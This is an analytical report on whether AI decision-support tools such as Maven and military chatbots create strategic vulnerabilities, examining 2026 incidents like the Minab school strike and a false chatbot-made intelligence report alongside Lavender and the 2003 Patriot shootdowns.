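# Are AI decision-support tools a strategic vulnerability for armed forces?

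## What are these tools, and what does it mean to call them a strategic vulnerability?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers assessments, rankings or options to a person who decides. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. Early versions followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Most new ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some include large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

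In 2026, AI decision-support tools became ordinary equipment in the US military. Pentagon officials credit the Maven Smart System with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. They have also opened a portal of commercial chatbots to a workforce of three million. Some analysts argue that software built to optimise speed or a measurable score creates a weakness that adversaries can exploit and a new way for leaders to widen a war by mistake. Others reply that the weaknesses are old ones, that officers distrust the software more than they defer to it, and that an army without it would be worse off. To judge between these views, we need to be fairly exact about what the tools do and what calling them a "strategic vulnerability" implies.

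### From a drone picture to an order

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision-support systems in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. Software that sorts raw intelligence and builds a picture of the situation helps with observing and orienting. Software that generates and ranks courses of action (the candidate plans that planners put to a commander) helps with deciding.

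Maven covers most of that loop in one program. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Suppose a drone films a vehicle parked under trees. The video enters Maven as one feed among many; US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model detects the vehicle, draws a yellow box around it and adds a label, such as "missile launcher". An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

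Maven shows the detection on a shared map with other information about the area from radar, intercepted signals and documents. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. When a user selects the target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

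Written reports are handled differently, by language models. Palantir, the American company that built the platform, connects these models to it through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and analysts can question them in plain English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A commander might therefore see an informant's two-page report as half a sentence in a summary.

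People act at two points in the drone example, first to validate the label and then to order the strike. Much of the selection has already happened by the time they order it. If the vehicle is a water tanker and the analyst missed this, the algorithm will still match it with a suitable munition, and nothing in the ranking will look odd. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) makes the general point that commanders increasingly weigh an algorithm's priorities where they might have weighed unfiltered data. That is fair, although generals have rarely seen unfiltered data, because their staffs filtered it. It is newer for one program to do the filtering for a great many headquarters at once, and nobody can question a trained model about its reasons as they could a captain.

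### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind in military use is the classical optimiser, which searches for the option that scores highest on a stated measure, called the objective. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, did this for transport. Its developers built a prototype in eight weeks, and US Transportation Command received it in 1991, when the army had to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. Planners used it to check whether a movement plan was feasible and to revise it quickly if not. By 1995 its savings had matched everything that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI over the previous thirty years. An optimiser can have a bad objective or bad inputs, but its rules are explicit, so an expert can trace a strange answer to its cause.

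Machine-learning systems that detect and rank targets learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. To teach a model to recognise a missile launcher, developers show it many labelled images, and its internal settings adjust until its labels match theirs. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply this method to drone video. Analysts were then working sixteen-hour days watching the feeds, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the congressional testimony of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over and built the wider platform. The characteristic weakness of learned systems is that they are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, as wartime settings tend to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown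 University, calls this problem context shift.

Language models are the newest kind of decision-support tool, and the kind most military personnel will encounter. They are available on GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model followed on 31 August 2026, while a contract dispute with Anthropic kept its model, Claude, off the platform. The approved versions may handle sensitive but not classified information. A release from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the intended work. Users have also built their own assistants, known as agents, on the portal, and Stanley's testimony mentions some that give real-time guidance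 on the law of armed conflict.

Language models write fluent prose, which makes their errors harder to spot than a misplaced yellow box. CSET warns that such models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. GenAI.mil is still some distance from the battlefield, and a supply officer who drafts a memo on it is using decision support only in a loose sense. The language models inside Maven, which run on classified networks, matter more for decisions about force. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon plans to take GenAI.mil to higher levels of classification, which may bring it closer to such decisions.

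In practice, the three kinds of tool increasingly appear in the same interface. Transportation Command, where DART was first used, now builds its logistics tools in Maven. It built about 33 applications and bots in the first two weeks of the Iran war, and roughly half remain in use, according to one of its officials in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One of them summarised diplomatic cables that might affect access to bases and airspace. It still helps to distinguish the types when judging an argument, because evidence that a chatbot invents sources has little bearing on a transport scheduler.

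None of these tools is an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately and insist that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The Polish defence ministry, which has just bought Maven, also stresses the difference. It gives an assurance that an authorised human always keeps the decision to act, according to Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir*. But the distinction depends on who decides, and the software can be much the same in both cases. A vision model that draws boxes around objects for an analyst could also steer a drone in its last seconds of flight. A person who approves every recommendation without looking at it still counts, by definition, as the one who decides.

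### Who uses them in 2026

Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, has Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September, a period that included the Iran war. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of how many people use Maven for targeting, because Marines also file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and Stanley has described further uses in supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. GenAI.mil has far more users, according to the September count in *GenAI.mil saw more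 than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

Allies have adopted these tools too. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. Ukrainian forces use Maven and other Palantir products to help intercept Russian attack drones and plan strikes deep inside Russia, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. In late November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million that will give every branch of its forces access, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

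Much less is publicly known about other countries' systems, and Wood and colleagues concede that writing about secret military software involves some educated guesswork. Israeli forces have used target-nominating tools in Gaza, and press reports have made two of them, the Gospel and Lavender, widely known. Chinese military writers have a doctrine of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI runs through every part of a future conflict. Annett and Giordano see rivals' pursuit of that idea as one of the pressures on American forces to adopt AI quickly, though the doctrine is weak evidence of what tools Chinese staffs actually use. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, has voiced a fear of hidden weaknesses in such tools, as American critics have. VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ* reports that on 26 November 2026 he called for home-grown AI models, arguing that outsiders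 could disable foreign software remotely or secretly adjust it.

### Levels of war and kinds of escalation

Military thinkers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the single engagement, such as a platoon attacking a farmhouse or a frigate defending itself against a missile. At the operational level, commanders arrange many engagements into a campaign. The strategic level concerns the war as a whole, including whether to fight it, for what purpose, and when to stop. According to CSET, commanders' interest in decision support is mostly at the operational level, where they have to integrate a lot of information quickly.

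The levels are less separate on screen than manuals describe. Stanley told Congress that Maven gives decision-makers a "single-pane-of-glass" view, from the forward-deployed operator to the President. This has clear advantages, but a wrong label that once would have stayed with one unit, or been questioned by each headquarters on its way up, can now appear on a map in the capital as soon as the unit sees it.

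Such an error matters most when it changes the size of a conflict. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it comes about in three ways:

- Deliberate escalation is chosen. A government bombs a port because it wants the other side to see that the war has grown.
- Inadvertent escalation happens when an intended act crosses a line that its author did not see. An air force destroys a radar to protect its bombers, unaware that the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack.
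- Accidental escalation begins with an act that was itself a mistake, such as a missile fired at a neutral ship that somebody had taken for a hostile one.

A decision-support system could contribute to any of these mistakes by ranking the port first, leaving out the radar's second purpose or mislabeling the ship. The remedies differ. Better ship recognition, for example, would not help a commander who has correctly identified a radar but misjudged what it means to the enemy.

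Strategic stability is the condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Software can weaken it even if all its outputs are correct. If a government believes that a rival's tools could find and hit its own missiles within minutes, it has a reason to launch early or build more missiles, even if the belief is false.

### What the claim requires

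People use "vulnerability" loosely in this debate. For example, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that chatbots are so convenient that users will grow careless about what they upload, and that each new connection gives a hostile intelligence service another way in. This may well be right, though the essay acknowledges that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach. But the risk that secrets will leak is different from the risk that commanders will make worse decisions because of the software's advice, which the essay doesn't describe.

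A strategic vulnerability, in the stricter sense, is a weakness that could change the course of a war or crisis, not just the result of one engagement, if it is exploited or leads to a failure. A decision-support system is a strategic vulnerability only if it meets all four of the following conditions.

1. Dependence: decisions rest on the tool, so that people would have chosen differently, or much later, without it.
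2. Failure: the tool goes wrong, either by itself or because an adversary has made it go wrong.
3. Escape: the error gets past the people and procedures that ought to catch it.
4. Reach: the result matters beyond one engagement.

The questions that follow test these conditions against incidents, experiments and simulations. Some of the evidence on each is already visible.

Dependence on these tools is growing, at least as a matter of habit. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports Stanley's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and a force can no longer fall back on a system it has retired. The 13,000 targets in Iran show that the software was used, but they are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem, because an unknown share were fixed sites that planners would have struck anyway.

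Few dispute that these tools sometimes fail. CSET attributes these failures to settings unlike the training data, skewed information about friendly and enemy forces, and a scarcity of data about war. It adds that some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, have no certain answer. An opponent can skew the information further through deception, which armies practised long before computers existed. It remains unclear how often the tools fail in real use and how easily an enemy can make them fail.

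Whether a tool's error affects a decision depends on the people using the tool. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the user to reject it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the habit of rejecting output that is correct. A staff prone to aversion is unlikely to act on a false alarm, but it may also dismiss a real warning that matters.

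Reach is the hardest condition to meet, because most strikes on wrong targets do not change the course of a war, however terrible they are for the people there. An error can change it by hitting something sensitive, such as the forces of a nuclear-armed state, or by being repeated many times. If a hundred headquarters use the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas a hundred staffs working separately would make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

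The four conditions are not independent, which complicates any attempt to estimate the risk by multiplying four probabilities. Dependence makes escape more likely, because a headquarters that has cut its staff in return for speed has fewer people to notice that something is wrong. But failure tends to reduce dependence, because users soon stop trusting a tool that is wrong every day. The worrying case is when users stop checking a tool that has been right for months, then use it in a situation that its training data did not contain.

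## What has gone wrong in use so far?

Few failures of military decision-support tools are publicly known, and armed forces have seldom described them in full. Four cases have enough detail to reconstruct: the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, and two from 2026, the near-boarding of a Chinese ship and the destruction of a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

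### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an AI chatbot had helped produce it, as Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

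Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had made it, and called off the operation.

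The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, although the software did just what the analyst asked. Officers could have recognized a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but this one was in the usual format and looked like the reports they had relied on for years. Apparently nothing on the page warned them to treat it differently.

People caught the error, but very late, and nobody has explained what prompted them to check. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says no information has emerged about what checks, if any, were made before the report reached the people preparing the boarding. A routine review may have caught the mistake, in which case the safeguard worked with little time to spare. But if it was caught only because one officer happened to have a doubt, the next such report could easily get through.

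The sourcing is thin. CNN relied on four anonymous people, only two of whom described the boarding party and the airborne aircraft, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, so outsiders cannot confirm one source's verdict that the report was "entirely false". It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its use of classified intercepts suggests a government system, unless the analyst pasted them in.

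The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

A source also told CNN that the report "almost started a war", a claim that is harder to judge. In a 1993 precedent that involved no AI, the United States said a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. This angered Beijing but did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been riskier than an agreed inspection, especially if the crew had resisted. Any clash would have been accidental escalation, because the boarding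 itself would have been a mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on anonymous interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and with more than two dozen other people.

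The error began years before anyone entered the site into Maven. The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. The Corps is the most powerful force in Iran's military. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst logged changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. That database still listed the building as a Guard facility in 2026.

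In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Minab site was among the candidates entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such target lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims, but with Maven they did much of this in minutes.

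Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say where this expectation came from. No one from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the school. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises the same investigation, adds that those involved were highly confident throughout that the site belonged to the Guard.

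People with knowledge of the strike disagree over how much to blame the software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the analysts who build target lists. The compound was probably on a list of fixed sites that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas AI, in this account, mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti suggests that AI could have prevented the disaster, since comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school. Just Security, a law and policy site, also notes officials' view that an AI system was unlikely to have caused the error.

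Other evidence suggests that the software played a larger part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, which goes well beyond tracking moving objects. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. They spoke six months after Albergotti's sources, when the inquiry was nearly complete. However, nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model that worked with Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

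Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be correct. Maven seems to have ranked a site that government records described as military, and the ranking may have been sound given those records. But after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. So it was possible to build the check that some staff mistakenly thought they had when they went to war.

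Nobody has shown that the planners ever saw the 2019 note, so on present evidence it is more accurate to say that warnings were "missed" than that they were "ignored", as some accounts do. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also uses "missed". The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school, yet the dividing walls were up by 2017. Either the pictures were older than reported, or the people who looked at them did not recognise what they saw.

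Outdated databases can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for their intended target and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. At Minab, Maven's main contribution was probably speed, which removed hours in which somebody might have looked at a newer image, though whether anybody would have done so is guesswork. The demand for speed came from people. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from reacting to an attack, particularly in an operation launched by choice.

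The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike. In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for them. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* said the report was still unreleased on 26 November. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. United Nations investigators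 concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

Much of this case is well supported. Anyone can check the satellite pictures, and the missile fragments match Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have. Maven's part in it is less certain, because the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a program or a budget cut, and from a company with a contract to protect. Early accounts also conflicted over what the planners thought they were hitting. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said the planners had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

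### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army had relied on the system early in the Gaza war to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

According to the officers, Lavender was trained on data about known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. The army chose a cutoff, and people who scored above it became candidates for attack. Lowering the cutoff lengthened the list, which held about 37,000 names at its peak.

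About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged Lavender right in about 90 per cent of cases. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name. One described spending around 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. A second program sent an alert when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there, with his family. The officers knew that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

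If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This figure is rough because the list changed with the cutoff and the sample measured only agreement with the judgement of Israeli intelligence, which could be mistaken. The air force also did not strike everyone on the list.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, it denied using an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database was not a list of people whom forces could attack. It added that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that the target met the requirements of international law.

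The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the fighting of 2021. The Guardian reported the talk in April 2024, days after the Lavender story. The colonel also said that people made the decisions, which fits the rest of the military's reply. The main dispute is over how carefully those people checked. The six officers agree on so much detail that their accounts are fairly good evidence, but they have published no documents, and nobody has publicly traced a particular strike back to a Lavender score.

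If the officers are right, the army measured the machine's error rate, decided it was acceptable, and removed most of the checking that would have reduced it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that was already old when US forces took it to Iraq in 2003. Its computer tracks flying objects, classifies them and recommends which ones to shoot at. In automatic mode it can fire by itself, so it falls between decision-support tools and autonomous weapons. It used hand-written rules rather than machine learning.

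On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent a request for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming for them, and fired, killing both airmen.

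In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the conclusions of its board of inquiry, which found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Training had also taught crews to trust the system and given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

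A day later, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane. No one was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

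In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that crews had used a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks that never came, and called for more human control. This is the best documented of the four cases, because two official bodies investigated it and published their conclusions within two years.

### Faults in the tool and faults in checking

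The tool itself plainly failed in two cases, when the chatbot misread a cargo and when the Patriot's computer misidentified aircraft as missiles. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender worked about as well as its users thought, and they chose to act on output they knew was wrong one time in ten. At Minab, the known fault was in the data that Maven passed on.

People had a chance to intervene in all four cases, but their checks were weak. The Patriot crew had a minute to intervene and no independent information. The Minab planners had more time, but it seems each could assume that someone else had verified the site, and that some assumed Maven had. Experiments on automation bias are a better test of whether people generally trust such systems too much, because any handful of disasters will make users look credulous.

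Comparison with the older case also weakens the common excuse that targeting decisions have to be made quickly. A crew that thinks a missile is heading for its radar does have to decide quickly, but the school at Minab had stood on the same spot for a decade, so the target itself did not require haste. The haste came from the plan of attack, and a tool that can produce a target list in minutes makes such a plan easier to order.

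Of the four errors, only the one about the Chinese ship could obviously have led to a wider war, and it was the only one people caught. It also depended most clearly on the tool, because without the chatbot there would probably have been no report to act on. The other three killed people, but there is no good evidence that any of them changed the course of the war in which it happened.

None of the four cases shows an adversary exploiting a tool. Nobody has suggested that China planted false clues about the cargo or that Iran arranged for the school to stay on an American target list. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because the victim of a successful deception may never find out, and a government that does has good reason to keep quiet.

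### Why published failures cannot give a failure rate

It is tempting to count the known failures and conclude that these tools are either dangerous or remarkably safe. The trouble is that the number of published failures depends on three things:

published failures = number of uses × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes public

Suppose a force uses a tool 100,000 times and the press reports two failures. If half of all failures become public, there were four, or one in 25,000 uses. But the press would also report two failures if there were 2,000, or one in 50 uses, and only one in a thousand became public.

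Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public than others. A missile that hits a school leaves ruins and grieving parents, and a false report reaches CNN if several people are alarmed enough to talk. Journalists usually have nothing to find when software misses a real launcher or an analyst quietly rejects a bad label. Known cases therefore over-represent false alarms that led, or nearly led, to action.

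Even with a complete list of failures, the failure rate would depend on what counts as a use. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, according to the Defense Science Board, and the Patriot air-defence system shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If only those missiles and the two aircraft are counted, 18 per cent of the targets were friendly.

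Measuring a tool's failure rate would require checking a random sample of its outputs against the truth, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The closest example in the four cases is the hand-checked sample of Lavender's names, which is known only from anonymous officers. To learn whether a tool makes matters worse, an army would also need to know the error rate of staff doing the same work without it. Staff also make mistakes without such tools, as the cases of the embassy in Belgrade and the *Yinhe* show.

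## Can optimising what is measured lead to worse decisions?

Better facts would have prevented the errors over the Chinese ship, the school in Minab and the Patriots' targets. But an optimiser can recommend a bad option even if every input is true, the code has no faults and no enemy interferes. This can happen when the objective it scores options against omits something important. Staff who check the software for errors will not find any, because it is working as its designers intended.

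### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information available, so it includes identifying the vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Lindsay's later essay *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* illustrates the difference with an umbrella. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

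Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgment, because somebody has to decide which predictions are worth acting on. How far a machine can take over depends on the task's data and goals. Logistics suits automation because it has plentiful data and agreed goals. Automation is risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, as is often the case in targeting. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult goals, so people have to guide and audit the software. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and agreed goals, so people keep the advantage there.

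Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote two years before ChatGPT appeared, and their distinction between prediction and judgement is now less clear. A language model will readily recommend taking an umbrella, by predicting what people usually prefer. That is good enough for umbrellas, but less satisfactory when a government is deciding how many sailors' lives an open strait is worth, because somebody must have the authority to make that choice and answer for it.

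Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if software gets good at solving a problem, an intelligent enemy will change the problem, by inventing tactics that are hard to detect, pursuing unexpected aims or presenting targets that are morally awkward to hit. If an AI-enabled force depends more on judgment, the enemy also has more reason to attack judgment, by setting allies against each other or making the public doubt the cause. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think wars fought with AI may be long and indecisive, whereas many commentators expect them to be fast.

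The war with Iran offers some evidence that optimising what is measured can lead to worse decisions. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* describes American aircraft hitting air defences, command centres and missile sites while the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed and Iran retaliated across the region. Iran could not win by destroying more targets, so it fought in other ways. But it had threatened to close the strait for decades before Maven existed, and weaker states have long avoided fighting on a stronger opponent's terms.

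### Efficiency without effect

A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for an aim that is hard to measure. The number of targets struck is a common one. According to Klare, the White House in April listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among those hit in Iran. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that targets, strikes and munitions are different quantities, that one target may take several strikes, and that militaries have no universal standard for what they should release. The White House figures do not show whether Iran was any closer to accepting American terms. They also do not prove that planners chose targets to raise the count.

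In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025), Rupert Barrett-Taylor, a former British defence analyst, and Gavin Wilde, a specialist in Russia and information warfare, make the broadest criticism of this way of fighting. They argue that Western forces treat war as calculable. Sensors record what they can measure, software builds a digital picture of the enemy from those records, and the force then attacks what the picture shows. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde borrow a distinction from the military historian Martin van Creveld between efficiency, which saves time and labour, and efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. A targeting process can efficiently establish that people are fighting, and where, without anyone asking why they fight.

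Most of Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's evidence predates modern AI. During the Vietnam War, American forces processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply lines. The project was expensive, at best mildly successful, and easy for the enemy to fool. Precision weapons made up 8 per cent of American munitions in the Gulf War of 1991 and 68 per cent in the Iraq War of 2003, yet the 2003 strikes aimed at senior Iraqi leaders missed them and killed more than 100 civilians. The US Army sent Human Terrain Teams to Iraq and Afghanistan to study the local population's culture. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde think commanders set this work aside because it did not fit a system built around surveillance and targeting.

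These cases show that better targeting does not guarantee victory, which few people would deny. They do not show that the wars would have gone better with less measurement, and the failure in Afghanistan had many other causes. The essay also claims that the pursuit of efficiency is partly a cover for institutional control, but this interpretation would be hard to test. The history is still useful because it shows that armed forces were mistaking output for progress long before they had machine learning. Critics of the new tools would therefore have to argue that the tools make this habit worse.

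### A ranking that reverses

The following example, in which all figures are invented, illustrates how decision-support tools might make decisions worse. A nuclear-armed rival has moved missile launchers towards a disputed border, and planners have three options. Plan A strikes the launchers along with the radars and command posts behind them, Plan B strikes only the launchers, and Plan C jams the launchers' communications and disperses the planners' own aircraft. The software scores each plan from 0 to 100 by how much it would reduce the rival's ability to attack over the next week.

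That score omits the chance that the plan sets off a wider war. Suppose a wider war counts as a loss of 500 points on the same scale. The planners multiply 500 by each plan's chance of causing one, then subtract this expected loss from the plan's measured gain.

| Plan | Measured gain | Chance of wider war | Expected escalation cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12% | 60 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 6% | 30 | 45 |
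| C | 60 | 1% | 5 | 55 |

The order reverses. A is best and C worst on measured gains alone, and checking the radar positions, however thoroughly, would not reveal a problem.

Leaving out the penalty for escalation has the same effect as setting it at zero, even if the reason for leaving it out is that nobody knows the right number. The correct ranking depends on that number. With these probabilities, A ranks first as long as the penalty for a wider war is below 250 points, and the ranking fully reverses above 300. The probabilities are poor predictions because there have been few crises between nuclear powers to learn from. The 500-point penalty is a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and both it and the probabilities are much harder to establish than the number of radars.

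Better software can widen the gap between a plan's score and its actual merit. If a program searches thousands of variants of Plan A for a higher score, it will favour those that hit the sites worth the most points. If losing those sites would also alarm the rival most, as may well be true of command posts and early-warning radars, a stronger search will produce a more dangerous plan. A stronger search doesn't add this danger when the highest-scoring sites are different from the ones the rival would be most alarmed to lose.

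Real tests of planning tools have mostly measured the first column. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human planners'. The tools took less than a minute, while the planners took about 19 minutes.

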